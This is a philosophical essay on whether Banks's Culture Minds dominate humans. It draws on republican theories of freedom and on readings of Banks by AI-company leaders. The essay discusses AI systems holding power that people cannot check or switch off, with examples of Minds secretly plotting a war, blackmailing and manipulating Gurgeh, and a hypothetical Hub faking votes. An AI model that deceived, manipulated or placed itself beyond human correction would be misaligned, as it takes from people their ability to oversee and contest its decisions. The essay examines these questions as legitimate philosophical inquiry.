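In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit explains that the Romans thought a slave was unfree however much latitude his master, or *dominus*, gave him, because he still depended on his master's will. Pettit has spent decades developing this idea under the name of republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party. In 1997 he wrote that one person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. On this view, people are free when nobody has that capacity over their most important choices, such as what to say and where to live.

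Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say whatever she likes at election time. She speaks without interference only because he allows it.

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligent machines. Many people who fear such machines hope to make them friendly, so that they care about human interests. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks a friendly machine would still enslave us, because "even a benevolent dictatorship is still a dictatorship". His argument runs roughly as follows:

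1. People are unfree if somebody can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if nobody ever does.
2. A power to interfere is arbitrary unless the people under it can contest its use and stop it.
3. Nobody could stop a superintelligence that wanted to interfere.
4. So people under a superintelligence would be unfree, however friendly it was.
5. Freedom matters so much that people shouldn't want such a machine to exist.

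Sparrow never mentions Banks, but most of the argument fits the Culture. A Hub controls its residents' transport and communications, so it can interfere with them at will, as a master can with a slave, and no human could stop it.

The residents of Masaq' Orbital can contest what its Hub does. Sparrow thinks a legitimate ruler must be "hostage to reason", meaning it must give reasons people accept and stop if they aren't convinced. The Hub listened well in the dispute over cable cars, but the residents couldn't have made it give way. Sparrow says the ultimate check on a government is the people's ability to overthrow it, and the Culture's humans can't do that.

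Freedom may not matter enough to justify wishing the Minds did not exist, though. Sparrow wants researchers to stop before they build a superintelligence, but the Minds already exist, and thirty trillion people and machines live well with their help. He also allows that people should perhaps accept such a master if the benefits were spectacular, and the four centuries of healthy life that people have in the Culture would probably qualify.

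Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye with no good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people under a superintelligence would fail it, because they would try to please the machine as a dog tries to please its owner. The Culture's humans don't behave like this. Gurgeh is rude to drones, and ships' passengers ask for detours to see supernovae. But this shows only that they feel safe. They could still have good reason to be afraid, and would then fail Pettit's test.

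### What if the ruler were God?

Morgan Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) replaces the machine in Sparrow's argument with God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. So anybody who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that there is no God. Luck sets aside the God who had a part in the death of Job's children and uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and free from irrational influences, and therefore perfectly good.

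The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God, and he suspected that a dislike of cosmic authority was common. The comparison with God won't trouble people who share his hope. God's rule is also easier to defend than a Mind's, because Swinburne's God couldn't be bad, while a Mind is good only if its makers did their work well.

But many people who love freedom would be glad if a good God existed, and Luck offers a way to reconcile the two attitudes. He imagines a future in which people have grown so attached to their luxuries that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. If their AI can never act against their interests, they destroy or subjugate everyone else in the galaxy. The future is plainly better if the AI can overrule them and stops the attacks. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, as much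 as we can have under a ruler that would interfere only when it was right to.

The Culture looks rather like this, since Contact stops would-be emperors. But in *Excession* some Minds plot a war against the Culture's neighbours, and the humans have no way to stop them.

Luck's example also concerns harm to others, which almost everyone thinks a government may prevent, so it doesn't show that a ruler may have unchecked power over people who threaten nobody. Luck turns to parents to support that claim. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents need some unchecked power over their children, because removing it entirely would destroy the intimacy that children need. Luck admits that adults are different. Children also grow up and take charge of their lives, whereas a 300-year-old Culture citizen has no more power over the Hub than she had at twenty.

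His last example is a civilisation of wise and kindly aliens who could interfere with us but would do so only when it was right. He thinks it would be self-important to wish they didn't exist. Banks wrote a version of this in "The State of the Art", in which the ship *Arbitrary* secretly studies Earth. Pettit holds that a person can be under somebody's power without knowing it, so he would apparently have to say that everyone on Earth was less free while the ship was there. That sounds absurd, but less so given that a member of the crew proposed dropping a black hole into the planet.

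Koutsakis and Giannakaki's two-page response, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* (2024), calls Luck's approach highly problematic if we understand how a superintelligent AI works, and even more so if we don't. The second case seems more serious for the Culture, because Luck defends only the right kind of ruler, and people who don't understand their ruler will have trouble telling which kind they have. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would qualify.

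Luck agrees with Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would make us less free, and Sparrow agrees that we might sometimes have to accept it. They disagree mostly about whether the loss of freedom is worth it.

### A ruler that always gets it right

Suppose a football league lets its referee award each match to whichever side he likes, and he always chooses the side with more goals. Most people would still want to change the rule, even though he has never made a bad decision and perhaps never will.

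Pettit distinguishes a power to interfere in arbitrary ways from an arbitrary power to interfere, which is simply an unchecked one. By this definition, even the best Hub has an arbitrary power, as does the referee, who makes no arbitrary decisions. A defender of the Minds could say that their power isn't arbitrary because they reliably do what is good for people, but this would only show that they don't use it in arbitrary ways.

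The definition settles what to call the Hub's power, but not whether that power wrongs anyone. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), proposed that an authority is normally justified if people act on their own reasons better by following it than by deciding for themselves. A Hub that manages an Orbital's air supply easily meets this condition. Raz added that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A resident's career or religion might be such a matter, and perhaps so is the kind of society she belongs to. On Raz's view, the Hub may be entitled to run the air supply, but hiding a war from the voters looks much harder to defend.

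Pettit's further test is that when a decision goes against someone under a good system, they should have reason to think it was just tough luck and needn't reflect the authorities' ill will or indifference. The residents who tried to stop the cable cars could think that because they lost a vote, but Gurgeh couldn't, because Special Circumstances had picked him out and designed a trap for him.

### Whether other Minds are a check

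A Mind has more to fear from other Minds than from humans. Minds judge one another by how they treat people, and they can shun one that behaves badly. Pettit accepts that such pressure can sometimes protect people without help from the law. He says social norms, or the prospect of ostracism, may be enough to stop the rich from using certain powers against the poor.

Frederick Douglass described pressure of this kind in his *Narrative* (1845). He found that slaves in Baltimore had better food and clothing than slaves on the plantations, partly because their owners didn't want the neighbours to think them cruel. The neighbours' opinion made a difference to him, but he couldn't call on it when he needed it, and he remained a slave.

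The Culture's humans depend on the Minds' opinions of one another in much the same way. Disapproval from other Minds didn't stop the *Grey Area*, and the plotters in *Excession* avoided it by keeping their plan secret. Rivalry among Minds may work better, because many of them would presumably be ready to oppose a Hub that mistreated its residents. It would help much less against something most Minds want. Pettit thinks that dividing power between separate bodies protects people, but he expects citizens to uphold the division, and nobody asks the Culture's citizens to do that.

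### A character that cannot change

A Mind might be so good that it could never want to hurt anyone. Sparrow thinks that a guarantee of good behaviour isn't enough to keep people free, because the machine could still harm them if it wanted to. He seems to accept that they would remain free if its design made that desire impossible. But he doubts that a mind with fixed desires would be a real agent, or that anyone could build one.

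Luck answers that most of us couldn't sincerely want to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents. That seems right, and it suggests there is little difference between a mind that will never want to hurt people and one that can't want to, since either way the people depend on a character they didn't choose and can't correct.

A fixed character also helps only if somebody chose it well. Williamson's humanoids couldn't want to depart from their directive, and Aurora would have been much freer if they could have.

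Minds in the Culture aren't fixed in this way, as the *Grey Area* shows. Banks says what happens to machines that turn out wrong, so he evidently thought some would.

### When nothing will go wrong

The dispute between republicans and their critics is easiest to see if we suppose the Minds will never misuse their power. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies Pettit's idea to AI, lists Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer among his critics. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Kramer imagines a giant, stronger and cleverer than all his neighbours, who could easily rule them but dislikes the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours lose no freedom, because there is virtually no chance the giant will interfere.

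Kramer could say the same about the Minds, even though they haven't gone to live in the hills. On his approach, what matters is how likely the Minds are to interfere. Suppose a Hub has a one-in-a-million chance each year of turning on its residents. Over a life of four hundred years, that makes about one chance in 2,500, which most people would accept in exchange for what the Culture offers.

Pettit replies that we should worry both about the chance that something bad will happen and about somebody having us in their power. The first worry shrinks as the harm becomes less likely, but the second doesn't, because it is about the present. This is plausible when the person with power is a violent husband, but it is hard to tell how much of the horror in that case comes from what he might do.

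Niko Kolodny, whose book *The Pecking Order* (2023) Pettit is answering, instead objects to ranking as another person's inferior. Pettit points out that goodwill may then be enough to remove the problem. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If he wished her nothing but good and regretted having the power, Kolodny might have no objection left. By this standard, a Hub that treats its residents as equals does them no wrong, but a ship that only pretends to listen to its passengers might wrong them. Kolodny also counts gratitude to a powerful person for holding back as a kind of submission. Oddly, this implies that a rafter who thanks the Hub for leaving the lava open is worse placed than one who takes it for granted.

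### The welfare view

A welfarist asks what is missing from the life of someone on Masaq'. She accepts "the power to stop the Hub" as an answer only if lacking that power makes the person's life worse.

Whether powerlessness makes the Culture's humans worse off depends on what makes a life go well. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorts theories of well-being into three kinds. Some hold that a life goes well if it is pleasant, others that it goes well if people get what they want, and others that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether they want them or not. If only pleasure counts, power hardly matters to a happy citizen. If getting what one wants counts, a citizen who badly wants a say in how the Culture treats its neighbours is worse off without it, but one who has never thought about it isn't. On the third kind of theory, governing oneself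 might be one of the good things, in which case every human in the Culture lacks something good, even the happy ones.

Welfarists can also explain why the rest of us feel that a kind master wrongs his slave. Every real master was dangerous, since he could sell the slave's children, and he also took the slave's labour for nothing. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who says that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that any one of several things would be enough to condemn it. Nobody can sell a Culture citizen, make her work or keep her from leaving. If the feeling about kind masters comes from those other wrongs, it is little evidence that the Minds wrong the people they rule.

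### What each side has to accept

Welfarists have trouble explaining why some of the things the Minds might do would be wrong. Suppose the Hub of Masaq' had thrown away the votes on the cable cars and announced its own result, and the residents were just as pleased and never found out. A welfarist can object that a Hub that faked votes would probably go on to do worse, but if it never did, she has to say that nobody was wronged. She would have to say the same about the blackmail of Gurgeh if the trip made his life better on the whole. She could avoid these conclusions by counting self-government as a large part of well-being, but then she would agree with Pettit about most cases.

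Republicans have to say that a Norwegian who can help vote out her government is freer, in an important respect, than someone on Masaq' who can live for four centuries, become a man or a woman as she pleases, and move to another Orbital tomorrow. Some people will accept that, but they may find it harder to say how anyone could end the domination. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that republicans usually recommend reforming institutions, and that this doesn't help when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

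Giving humans a switch to turn off a Hub Mind would end its domination of them, but they would then dominate it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which discusses a human veto over AI systems, notes that a veto people can use at any time, for any reason, is itself an arbitrary power. The veto would wrong a machine that had the same claim to freedom as people. The paper leaves aside whether machines have that claim, but an account of the Culture has to address it, because Minds are citizens too.

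A Mind can't easily make itself as weak as a human, so it would be unfair to blame it just for being strong. Pettit thinks a complaint about domination doesn't always need a culprit, and says it may properly go to whoever can improve matters. In the Culture, that means the Minds, who could give up some of their discretion while keeping their abilities. For instance, they could let any resident bring a complaint about her Hub before Minds from other Orbitals, and promise publicly to enforce the decision. The residents would still depend on the judges' good faith, but they would have a check they could use themselves. The Mind in charge of Masaq' picked its own successor when it decided to die, but it could have let the residents choose.

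## Whether the Minds leave humans anything that matters to do

A court of Minds could protect the residents of Masaq' from a bad Hub, but it wouldn't give them anything to do. In an appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, which SuperSummary reproduces, Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless". Contact's good works among poorer civilisations meet that need, and he calls them the "sole justification" for the easy life the Culture's people lead.

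In his essay seven years later, Banks described it more mildly, as a feeling that people want and get "vicariously" from Contact. The word fits, because most citizens have nothing to do with Contact. They are like people who are proud that their country sends doctors abroad but have never treated a patient themselves. In machines, curiosity largely replaces this feeling.

The novel goes further than the essay by implying that a pleasant life needs to be justified. This is odd, because we don't ask a happy child to justify her happiness.

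Heath thinks the need is real because most people get their sense of achievement from work. Without work, everything becomes a hobby, and he thinks hobbies can't give life meaning because it would make no difference if anyone stopped. He adds that people in liberal societies often find purpose in bringing freedom to others, which Contact does across the galaxy.

His claim about hobbies is too strong. Singing in a choir is optional, but if the only good tenor leaves, the others will miss him. People in the Culture still have friends, lovers and children who would miss them. Banks writes that most live in loose family groups of several generations, where a child has plenty of aunts, uncles and cousins. A Hub can't replace these relatives, even if it might be better company.

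### Aslan and the Minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI alignment since its early days, wants more for people than this. His essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) compares the Culture with Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help to free Narnia from the White Witch, but the lion Aslan gathers the army and defeats her. Yudkowsky thinks the children make no real difference to the outcome, and that the plot would make more sense without Aslan. He thinks the Minds spoil the Culture in the same way.

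Yudkowsky's first premise is that people with ordinary human emotions need others to need them. His second is that the Minds don't need humans, because a Mind can do whatever a human does, better and faster. Any job a Mind leaves to a human is therefore a kindness, one of the "cute little roles" that he thinks could never satisfy anyone.

He concludes that good works can't solve the problem, since the Minds could do those better too. He also calls them an unstable justification, because the Culture might one day run out of people to rescue. If life in the Culture is good, it doesn't need this justification, and if it isn't, the Culture should change it.

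Yudkowsky then asks readers to imagine the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds taking over as the main characters. He expects that they would prefer it. An admirer might object that nobody can have the wealth without the Minds that produce it. Yudkowsky answers that this concedes that the Minds are a drawback people accept to get the wealth, rather than part of the appeal.

One commenter said he would still want superintelligences around for the sake of diversity, and that he would never be the main character anyway. Almost nobody on Earth will be. But a dentist who will never change history still belongs to a species that decides what happens next, and Yudkowsky fears that humans would lose that role.

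Yudkowsky separates this complaint from the one about manipulation. He argues that even if the Culture's Minds never deceived anyone, its people would still have no destiny of their own. An admirer could propose forbidding the Minds to use people as pawns, but that would not meet his objection. The two complaints don't always apply to the same people. Special Circumstances tricked Gurgeh, but he brought down an empire, while his neighbours on Chiark Orbital have presumably kept their dignity and changed nothing.

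### Keeping superintelligences off the field

Yudkowsky objects to humans sharing a playing field with greater minds. Their existence alone doesn't trouble him, and he assumes the universe contains plenty of them. A keen member of a village chess club can be happy knowing there are grandmasters in Moscow, but he might give up if one of them joined the club and beat him every week.

He would keep superintelligences out of human affairs while people grow cleverer at a pace that suits them, until they can decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to make. He thinks the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no consciousness, so that its makers don't create a new kind of person before anyone has thought it through. People created later could start out as Minds, or have emotions that keep them from suffering when cleverer beings overshadow them.

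This would do more to give people purpose than to free them from domination. An unconscious superintelligence that could overrule everyone would still have them in its power, even if it left them the interesting work.

Letting people grow into Minds would also cause trouble. A commenter pointed out that somebody would want to become one at once, and would then overshadow the rest. Yudkowsky suggested making time pass more slowly for people who grow quickly, or separating them from the others. Either would need an authority able to hold people back, so people would give up some freedom to keep their sense of purpose.

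### Tyrants, trade and becoming a Mind

Another commenter argued that humans need the Minds because people who seek glory by force have ruined every earlier civilisation. The Culture's treatment of would-be emperors suggests that Banks partly agreed. But the Minds could guard against such people without also doing everyone else's work.

The same commenter thought the Minds might also need humans, because countries gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything, and a Mind could likewise gain by leaving some work to people. A second reader replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets with a given amount of resources, and a human can make one of either. Two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets between them. A Mind and a human can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, so the human adds one widget but uses resources that could have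 supported a second Mind.

The Culture has enough matter and energy that nobody needs to choose between humans and Minds, so its humans are not a burden. But making only one widget in every 501 would give them little motivation.

A better reply is that citizens could become more than human if they wanted to. Some have their personalities copied into machines, and the Culture has been through long periods in which people merged with machines or drastically altered their genes. Banks says the novels take place in a period when people alter themselves less, which will probably end. If people stay human because it is the fashion, they have little reason to blame the Minds for being more intelligent.

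It is less clear how far people could enhance their own minds. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, notes that many citizens have a neural lace, an implant that grows with the brain and gives perfect recall. She argues that they still can't match the Minds, because a brain can't grow to the size of a warehouse. Copying a person into a machine would avoid that limit, but Banks doesn't say in his essay whether the copy could become a Mind.

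A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that becoming a Mind would be worth the trouble, since Minds only ferry passengers and tinker with other civilisations. Banks thought Minds would find the galaxy inexhaustibly interesting. In *Excession* they also spend their spare time in what they call Infinite Fun, where they invent universes with different physical laws and play in them. If games satisfy the most intelligent beings in the galaxy, there seems little reason to think games are beneath everyone else.

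### Ziller and the Hub

The question is sharper in art. In *Look to Windward*, the Chelgrian composer Ziller has a commission to write a symphony commemorating the Idiran War, and he knows that the Hub of Masaq' Orbital could write music of the same sort. In an exchange quoted by readers in Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, he asks the Hub's avatar why he or anyone else should bother.

The avatar first answers that Ziller gets the feeling of achievement. Ziller asks what the listeners get, and the avatar says they would know that one of their own kind had written the music. If nobody told them who wrote it, it adds, someone would be hiding information from them, and if they didn't care, they would be unlike any humans it had ever met.

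The avatar then compares Ziller to a mountaineer who risks his life for days to reach a summit and finds people there who have flown up for a picnic. Ziller says he would be "pretty damned annoyed". The avatar agrees that landing there is rude, and thinks the visitors should share their food and admire the climbers. But it says the climbers could have flown up too if they had only wanted the view, and that "it is the struggle that they crave."

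This is a good answer for a composer, and experience on Earth supports it. People still play chess, although computers have long beaten the best players. The philosopher Bernard Suits, whom Heath cites, defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he argued that games would be the main occupation in a world of plenty. People in the Culture make obstacles for themselves. One man in *Excession* gives up his neural lace for a month-long festival, and although he keeps forgetting people's names, he enjoys having to ask them for information.

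But some climbs matter for their results. A volunteer who sets out to rescue an injured walker may struggle as hard as any mountaineer, but if a helicopter reaches him first, her climb achieves nothing. She ought to be pleased that he is safe, and we would think less of her if she said she had come for the struggle. Medicine, engineering and a good deal of politics also matter for their results. The Minds leave people free to climb for pleasure, but they can make human effort in these fields unnecessary by getting the results first. Music is partly protected because listeners care who wrote it, whereas hardly anybody cares who invented a vaccine.

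The Hub killed people in the war eight hundred years earlier, and it tells Ziller that it means to spend the rest of its existence protecting the residents of Masaq', for as long as they need it or until they no longer want it there. So at least one Mind needs humans, contrary to Yudkowsky's second premise. But it needs them as people to protect, and the Hub still does the useful work.

### Horza's objection

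Horza, who fights for the Idirans in *Consider Phlebas*, would probably say that people who invent their own obstacles are playing at life. He doesn't believe in the Idirans' religion, and they regard his kind as animals, but he supports them because they rely on themselves rather than machines and so, in his view, are "still part of life". He thinks the Culture is trying to remove the unfairness and mistakes that give life its point.

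Heath thinks Horza wants seriousness, and borrows the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of "strong evaluation", which means judging some desires to be worthier than others, not merely stronger. The Idirans live by such judgements, whereas the Culture gives even its warships joking names, such as *What Are the Civilian Applications?* Horza has also heard too many people from poorer planets talk enviously about the Culture's fun and drug glands.

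The Idirans show what is wrong with this ideal, because the point of their lives was to conquer everybody else. Heath argues that the Culture had a similar motive, since it was fighting to keep its belief in Contact's good works. Yudkowsky worries that the Culture will run out of victims to help. A more serious worry is that a society that needs victims to give it a purpose has a motive to find some.

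Horza also predicts that the Minds will one day notice how wasteful humans are. Fetlińska asks why the Minds put up with creatures so much slower than themselves, and finds an answer in their origins. In *Look to Windward*, AIs inherit some of the character of the civilisation that builds them. When other species tried to build AIs without any trace of their makers, the AIs Sublimed almost at once, leaving the physical universe. On this account, the Minds stay partly because they inherited some of their makers' character.

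Fetlińska also discusses Banks's short story "Descendant", in which an intelligent spacesuit carries its dead wearer for thirty-four days, though he slows it down. "Call it sentiment," it explains. If the Minds are like the suit, Horza's prediction is probably wrong, because humans don't have to be useful to be safe. A grandfather may not mind that he is no longer useful, but he can usually look back on a time when he was, and humans in the Culture may never have been.

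The Culture agent Fal 'Ngeestra points out that Horza's species, the Changers, were genetically designed for war, and she guesses that he hates himself more than he hates the machines. Her guess may explain his opinion, but it does not show that the opinion is false. He dies after trying to capture a stranded Mind for the Idirans, and the Mind later takes his name.

### Dying after four centuries

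Some readers think people in the Culture tire of life, as one might expect if it has no point. Citizens could live forever, but few choose to. Banks writes that they see death as "giving shape to life".

Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite understand why people in the Culture would choose to die. He suspects this is connected to how they don't seem to get any smarter as they age, and people who have stopped growing may indeed have less reason to go on living. One commenter accused the Minds of engineering the custom of choosing death. Another reader, responding to Boris the Brave, agreed that so many deaths might be an indictment of the Culture, but acknowledged having no experience of living for five hundred years. This reader also wondered what else the Culture could do, since it presumably already offers bored people more amusements and tries to change their minds.

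Deaths in the Culture cluster around the fourth century of life, which looks more like the result of biology or custom than of boredom. Deaths from boredom ought to come at every age, since some people would be tired of life at ninety and others would still enjoy it at five thousand. People's bodies do eventually age, so most who die are declining to prevent a natural death, which is different from suicide. *The Hydrogen Sonata* includes a man who has been alive since the Culture began, about ten thousand years earlier, without anyone forcing him to die.

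The custom of choosing to die after a few centuries still deserves some suspicion, because the Culture's manners support it. It also widens the gap between humans and Minds. The Hub of Masaq' remembers a war from eight centuries ago, while a woman who has spent three hundred years learning how her Orbital works will soon die, and a child will have to learn it from the beginning.

### Bostrom on a world with nothing left to do

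In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if technology could do everything for them. If machines only took over our jobs, we would still have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn. He also imagines a deeper redundancy, in which a drug keeps people fit, a machine puts knowledge straight into their brains, and an AI chooses their furniture better than they could. Hardly anything would then be worth doing for the sake of its results. The Culture hasn't gone quite that far, since its people still spend their lives learning things, perhaps because they like to.

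Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a life that really is boring. Technology could remove the feeling without changing the life. A Culture citizen could presumably use her drug glands to stop feeling useless. Banks instead sends Contact out to do something useful, which suggests he thought that feeling useful should have some basis in fact.

Bostrom is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what would be left for people to do. People could adopt goals that count only if they reach them by their own efforts, as Ziller's mountaineers do. Some older purposes might also survive because they depend on who carries them out. If a man promises a dying friend to visit her grave every spring, a machine can't keep the promise for him. A society could have many such purposes, but they wouldn't give people a say in what sort of galaxy to make.

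### Harm, wrong or neither

A retired nurse drives an elderly neighbour to hospital every Thursday, until the council starts a free minibus with a nurse on board. The neighbour is safer and more comfortable, but the retired nurse has lost her reason to leave the house. Losing the drives has harmed her, but nobody has wronged her, because she had no right to have her neighbour go on needing her. Similarly, the Minds may harm people by outdoing them, but do not seem to wrong them.

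Whether the Culture's humans have lost anything depends on the person. Boredom made Gurgeh's life worse by almost any standard. A citizen who enjoys her choir and her grandchildren, and has never wanted to do anything larger, is worse off only if useful work is good for people whether or not they want it. Most people would probably accept some loss of that kind in return for four centuries of good health.

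The nurse would have a real complaint if her neighbour secretly preferred the minibus but kept accepting lifts to humour her, because she would be spending her Thursdays on a pretence. The Minds would similarly wrong people if they invented problems for humans to solve or pretended not to know the answers. Fal 'Ngeestra's work for them seems genuine, though she would have trouble finding out if it weren't.

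She would also have a complaint if the council forbade her to look for other ways of helping. So the Minds would wrong people by stopping them from becoming cleverer or from founding a society without Minds. Banks doesn't show the Minds doing this to ordinary citizens, and Linter's ship helped him move to Earth.

Yudkowsky's title suggests that the makers of Minds are instead to blame. He says he would never, on his own authority, create a conscious superintelligence that might settle humanity's future, because he would be amputating other people's destiny. If the makers made an irreversible choice for everybody without asking, they wronged the people alive at the time, even if everyone ended up better off. In the Culture this happened thousands of years ago, and Banks left most of that history untold, so we can't tell whether anyone was asked.

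Today's citizens could still try to get some of the work back, for instance by voting that Contact leave its rescues to humans, who would be slower and make more mistakes. But people on other planets would then die so that the Culture's citizens could feel needed, and those people would have a much stronger complaint than the citizens have now.

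## What readers have concluded

Few people who have published opinions of the Culture ask whether the Minds wrong its citizens. Its best-known admirers run AI companies, and they mostly praise what it provides or stands for. Their opinions matter more than most readers' because they are trying to build machines that might one day resemble the Minds.

### Amodei on *The Player of Games*

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses *The Player of Games* at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the good that powerful AI could do. He describes the Culture as a society with principles much like his own. In the novel, Gurgeh beats the Emperor of Azad at a game in which players' strategies tend to reflect their politics. Amodei concludes that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a game designed by a ruthless society.

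Amodei thinks the Culture's values win because ordinary intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with. People readily agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and then that this applies to everyone's children. He expects many small decisions like these to lead to democracy and the rule of law, as a tendency if not inevitably, and he hopes AI will get us there sooner.

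Amodei is right about the game, since Gurgeh does come close to winning by playing as the Culture lives. But according to EBSCO's *The Culture Series by Iain Banks*, Gurgeh also realises that Contact designed his part in the tournament to discredit the game, and Azadian society with it. Amodei's closing paragraphs leave out Contact, the Minds, the blackmail that got Gurgeh to Azad and the threat of invasion that frightened the Emperor. Azad fell because a few machines used one player they had picked out of trillions, not because millions of people made small, decent decisions.

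Gurgeh's values also waver. HiLobrow's *SEMIOPUNK (22)* points out that he plays well because the Culture formed him, but feels more sympathy for the empire's values as he gets better at its game. Kara.Reviews' *the player of games* raises the same worry about the match in which the loser is castrated. Gurgeh still wanted to win, even though Culture medicine could have repaired him and his opponent would permanently lose the ability to have children. At this point the drone Flere-Imsaho took him round the city's slums and showed him the violent sexual broadcasts that the elite watch in private. The reviewer suspects that the drone had a purpose in doing so. Gurgeh went back to the game with new determination and won.

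So the Culture's values beat Azad's on the board, but only after a machine strengthened them in the man playing. A critic in HiLobrow's *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (4)* (2024) goes further and argues that the novel is about "playing to understand", not winning, and that winning matters mainly because it gives a player a reason to play well.

Amodei leaves out the Minds, which is a large omission in an argument that ends with autonomy, democracy and the rule of law. The Culture has no law, and Gurgeh's autonomy didn't protect him once Special Circumstances wanted to use him. Still, a writer who uses a novel as an illustration needn't retell its plot, and Amodei apologises in a footnote for bringing in science fiction.

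Amodei discusses powerlessness more directly earlier in the essay, without mentioning Banks. He doubts that a task loses its meaning because an AI could do it better. He enjoys video games and cycling up mountains without minding that somebody else is faster, and he thinks most meaning comes from other people. The Hub makes a similar argument to Ziller about climbers, and both arguments are less convincing when applied to medicine than to mountain climbing.

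He finds the economic problem harder. He imagines, among other arrangements, an economy in which AI systems give people resources for whatever the systems think worth rewarding, using a judgment "ultimately derived from human values". He says this idea and the others he lists have plenty of problems, and warns that some outcomes could be exploitative. People in such an economy would depend more on the machines' judgment than anyone on an Orbital does, because a Hub supplies its residents whether or not it approves of what they do.

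### Hassabis and Musk

In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026), the literary scholars Geoff Boucher and Emily McAvan collect remarks about Banks by Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind. Hassabis called the Culture series "brilliant" in 2018, and has also called it the best picture of a future after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most things. In a 2020 podcast he described it as a picture of a universe in which people have built AI and humanity "co-exists with it".

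The Culture isn't strictly humanity's future, since its ships visit Earth in the 1970s. Hassabis is presumably using it as a model of how people and machines could live together. But "co-exists" could equally describe two neighbours, so it leaves open who makes the decisions, and none of these remarks addresses that question.

Elon Musk has often praised Banks. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) quotes his 2018 post: "I am a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". He named several SpaceX craft after Culture ships, and in 2019 he recommended *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* to readers thinking of starting with *Excession*. Language Log's *The future of AI* reports that he told VivaTech, a technology fair, in 2024 that AI would probably bring Banks's kind of "space socialism".

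In July 2026 Musk gave *The Economist* a 90-minute interview. In *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, the magazine's report as reprinted by Hindustan Times, he predicts that AI may surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years, and that within ten years robots will produce so much that money becomes meaningless. He also predicts that work will be optional and that AI will eventually control almost everything. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* that Musk openly credited Banks with his ideas about the effects of AI. In the interview, Musk compared optional work to growing your own vegetables when you could buy them.

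Musk is franker than Amodei or Hassabis about who would be in charge. *Elon Musk's version* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by Il Foglio, reports his prediction that humans will no longer be in control, just as nobody can imagine chimpanzees leading a civilisation cleverer than they are. Adevărul's *Predicțiile lui Elon Musk despre viitor* reports that he expects people to lose control of the world in about ten years.

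Musk's comparison with chimpanzees makes it plausible that people would lose control, but it is an odd choice for an optimist. Chimpanzees already live alongside a cleverer species, and we have cut down much of their forest and caged many of them. They would do far better if we were more like the Minds. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether clever machines would treat us well, and it is even less useful for judging whether people would have a right to object if they did.

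In the same conversation, according to HuffPost's *Economist*, a Greek account of the interview, the editor reminded Musk that Banks was a socialist, and Musk answered that he dreamed more of a world like *Star Trek*. *Star Trek*'s Earth has given up money too, so this choice doesn't avoid socialism, but it does avoid machine rule, since people govern the Federation and captain its ships. If he meant the comparison seriously, he prefers a future in which humans are in charge to the one he predicts.

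### Critics of the admirers

Boucher and McAvan think the technology executives misread Banks in a way that is useful to them. They think the executives expect AI to end many people's careers before it makes everyone rich, and so need a story in which present suffering leads to paradise. Special Circumstances gives them one, because it does ugly things for the sake of a good society. Boucher and McAvan compare it to the "state of exception" described by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought that the real ruler is whoever can decide when the normal rules no longer apply. They argue that Banks treats all this with irony, and that a reader who misses the irony may conclude that clever people are entitled to manipulate others whenever the purpose is good.

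This danger is real, but the evidence that particular executives think this way is weak. Musk called his family office Excession, and Boucher and McAvan infer that he sees himself as a superior intellect, beyond current morality, using other people for a goal only he can see, but he may just have liked the book. They also take Amodei to mean that the Culture's values win because AI cuts short competition and violence, but he says they win because they are appealing. And they write that the Grand Marshal fires the shot that rebounds and kills Emperor Nicosar, when Nicosar fires it himself.

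Their criticism of the novels themselves is more relevant to whether the Culture's people are wronged. They think Banks makes it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, bypassing democracy. They don't discuss the votes on the Idiran War or the cable cars. Those votes don't prove the humans are in charge, but anyone who says the Culture has no politics needs to explain them.

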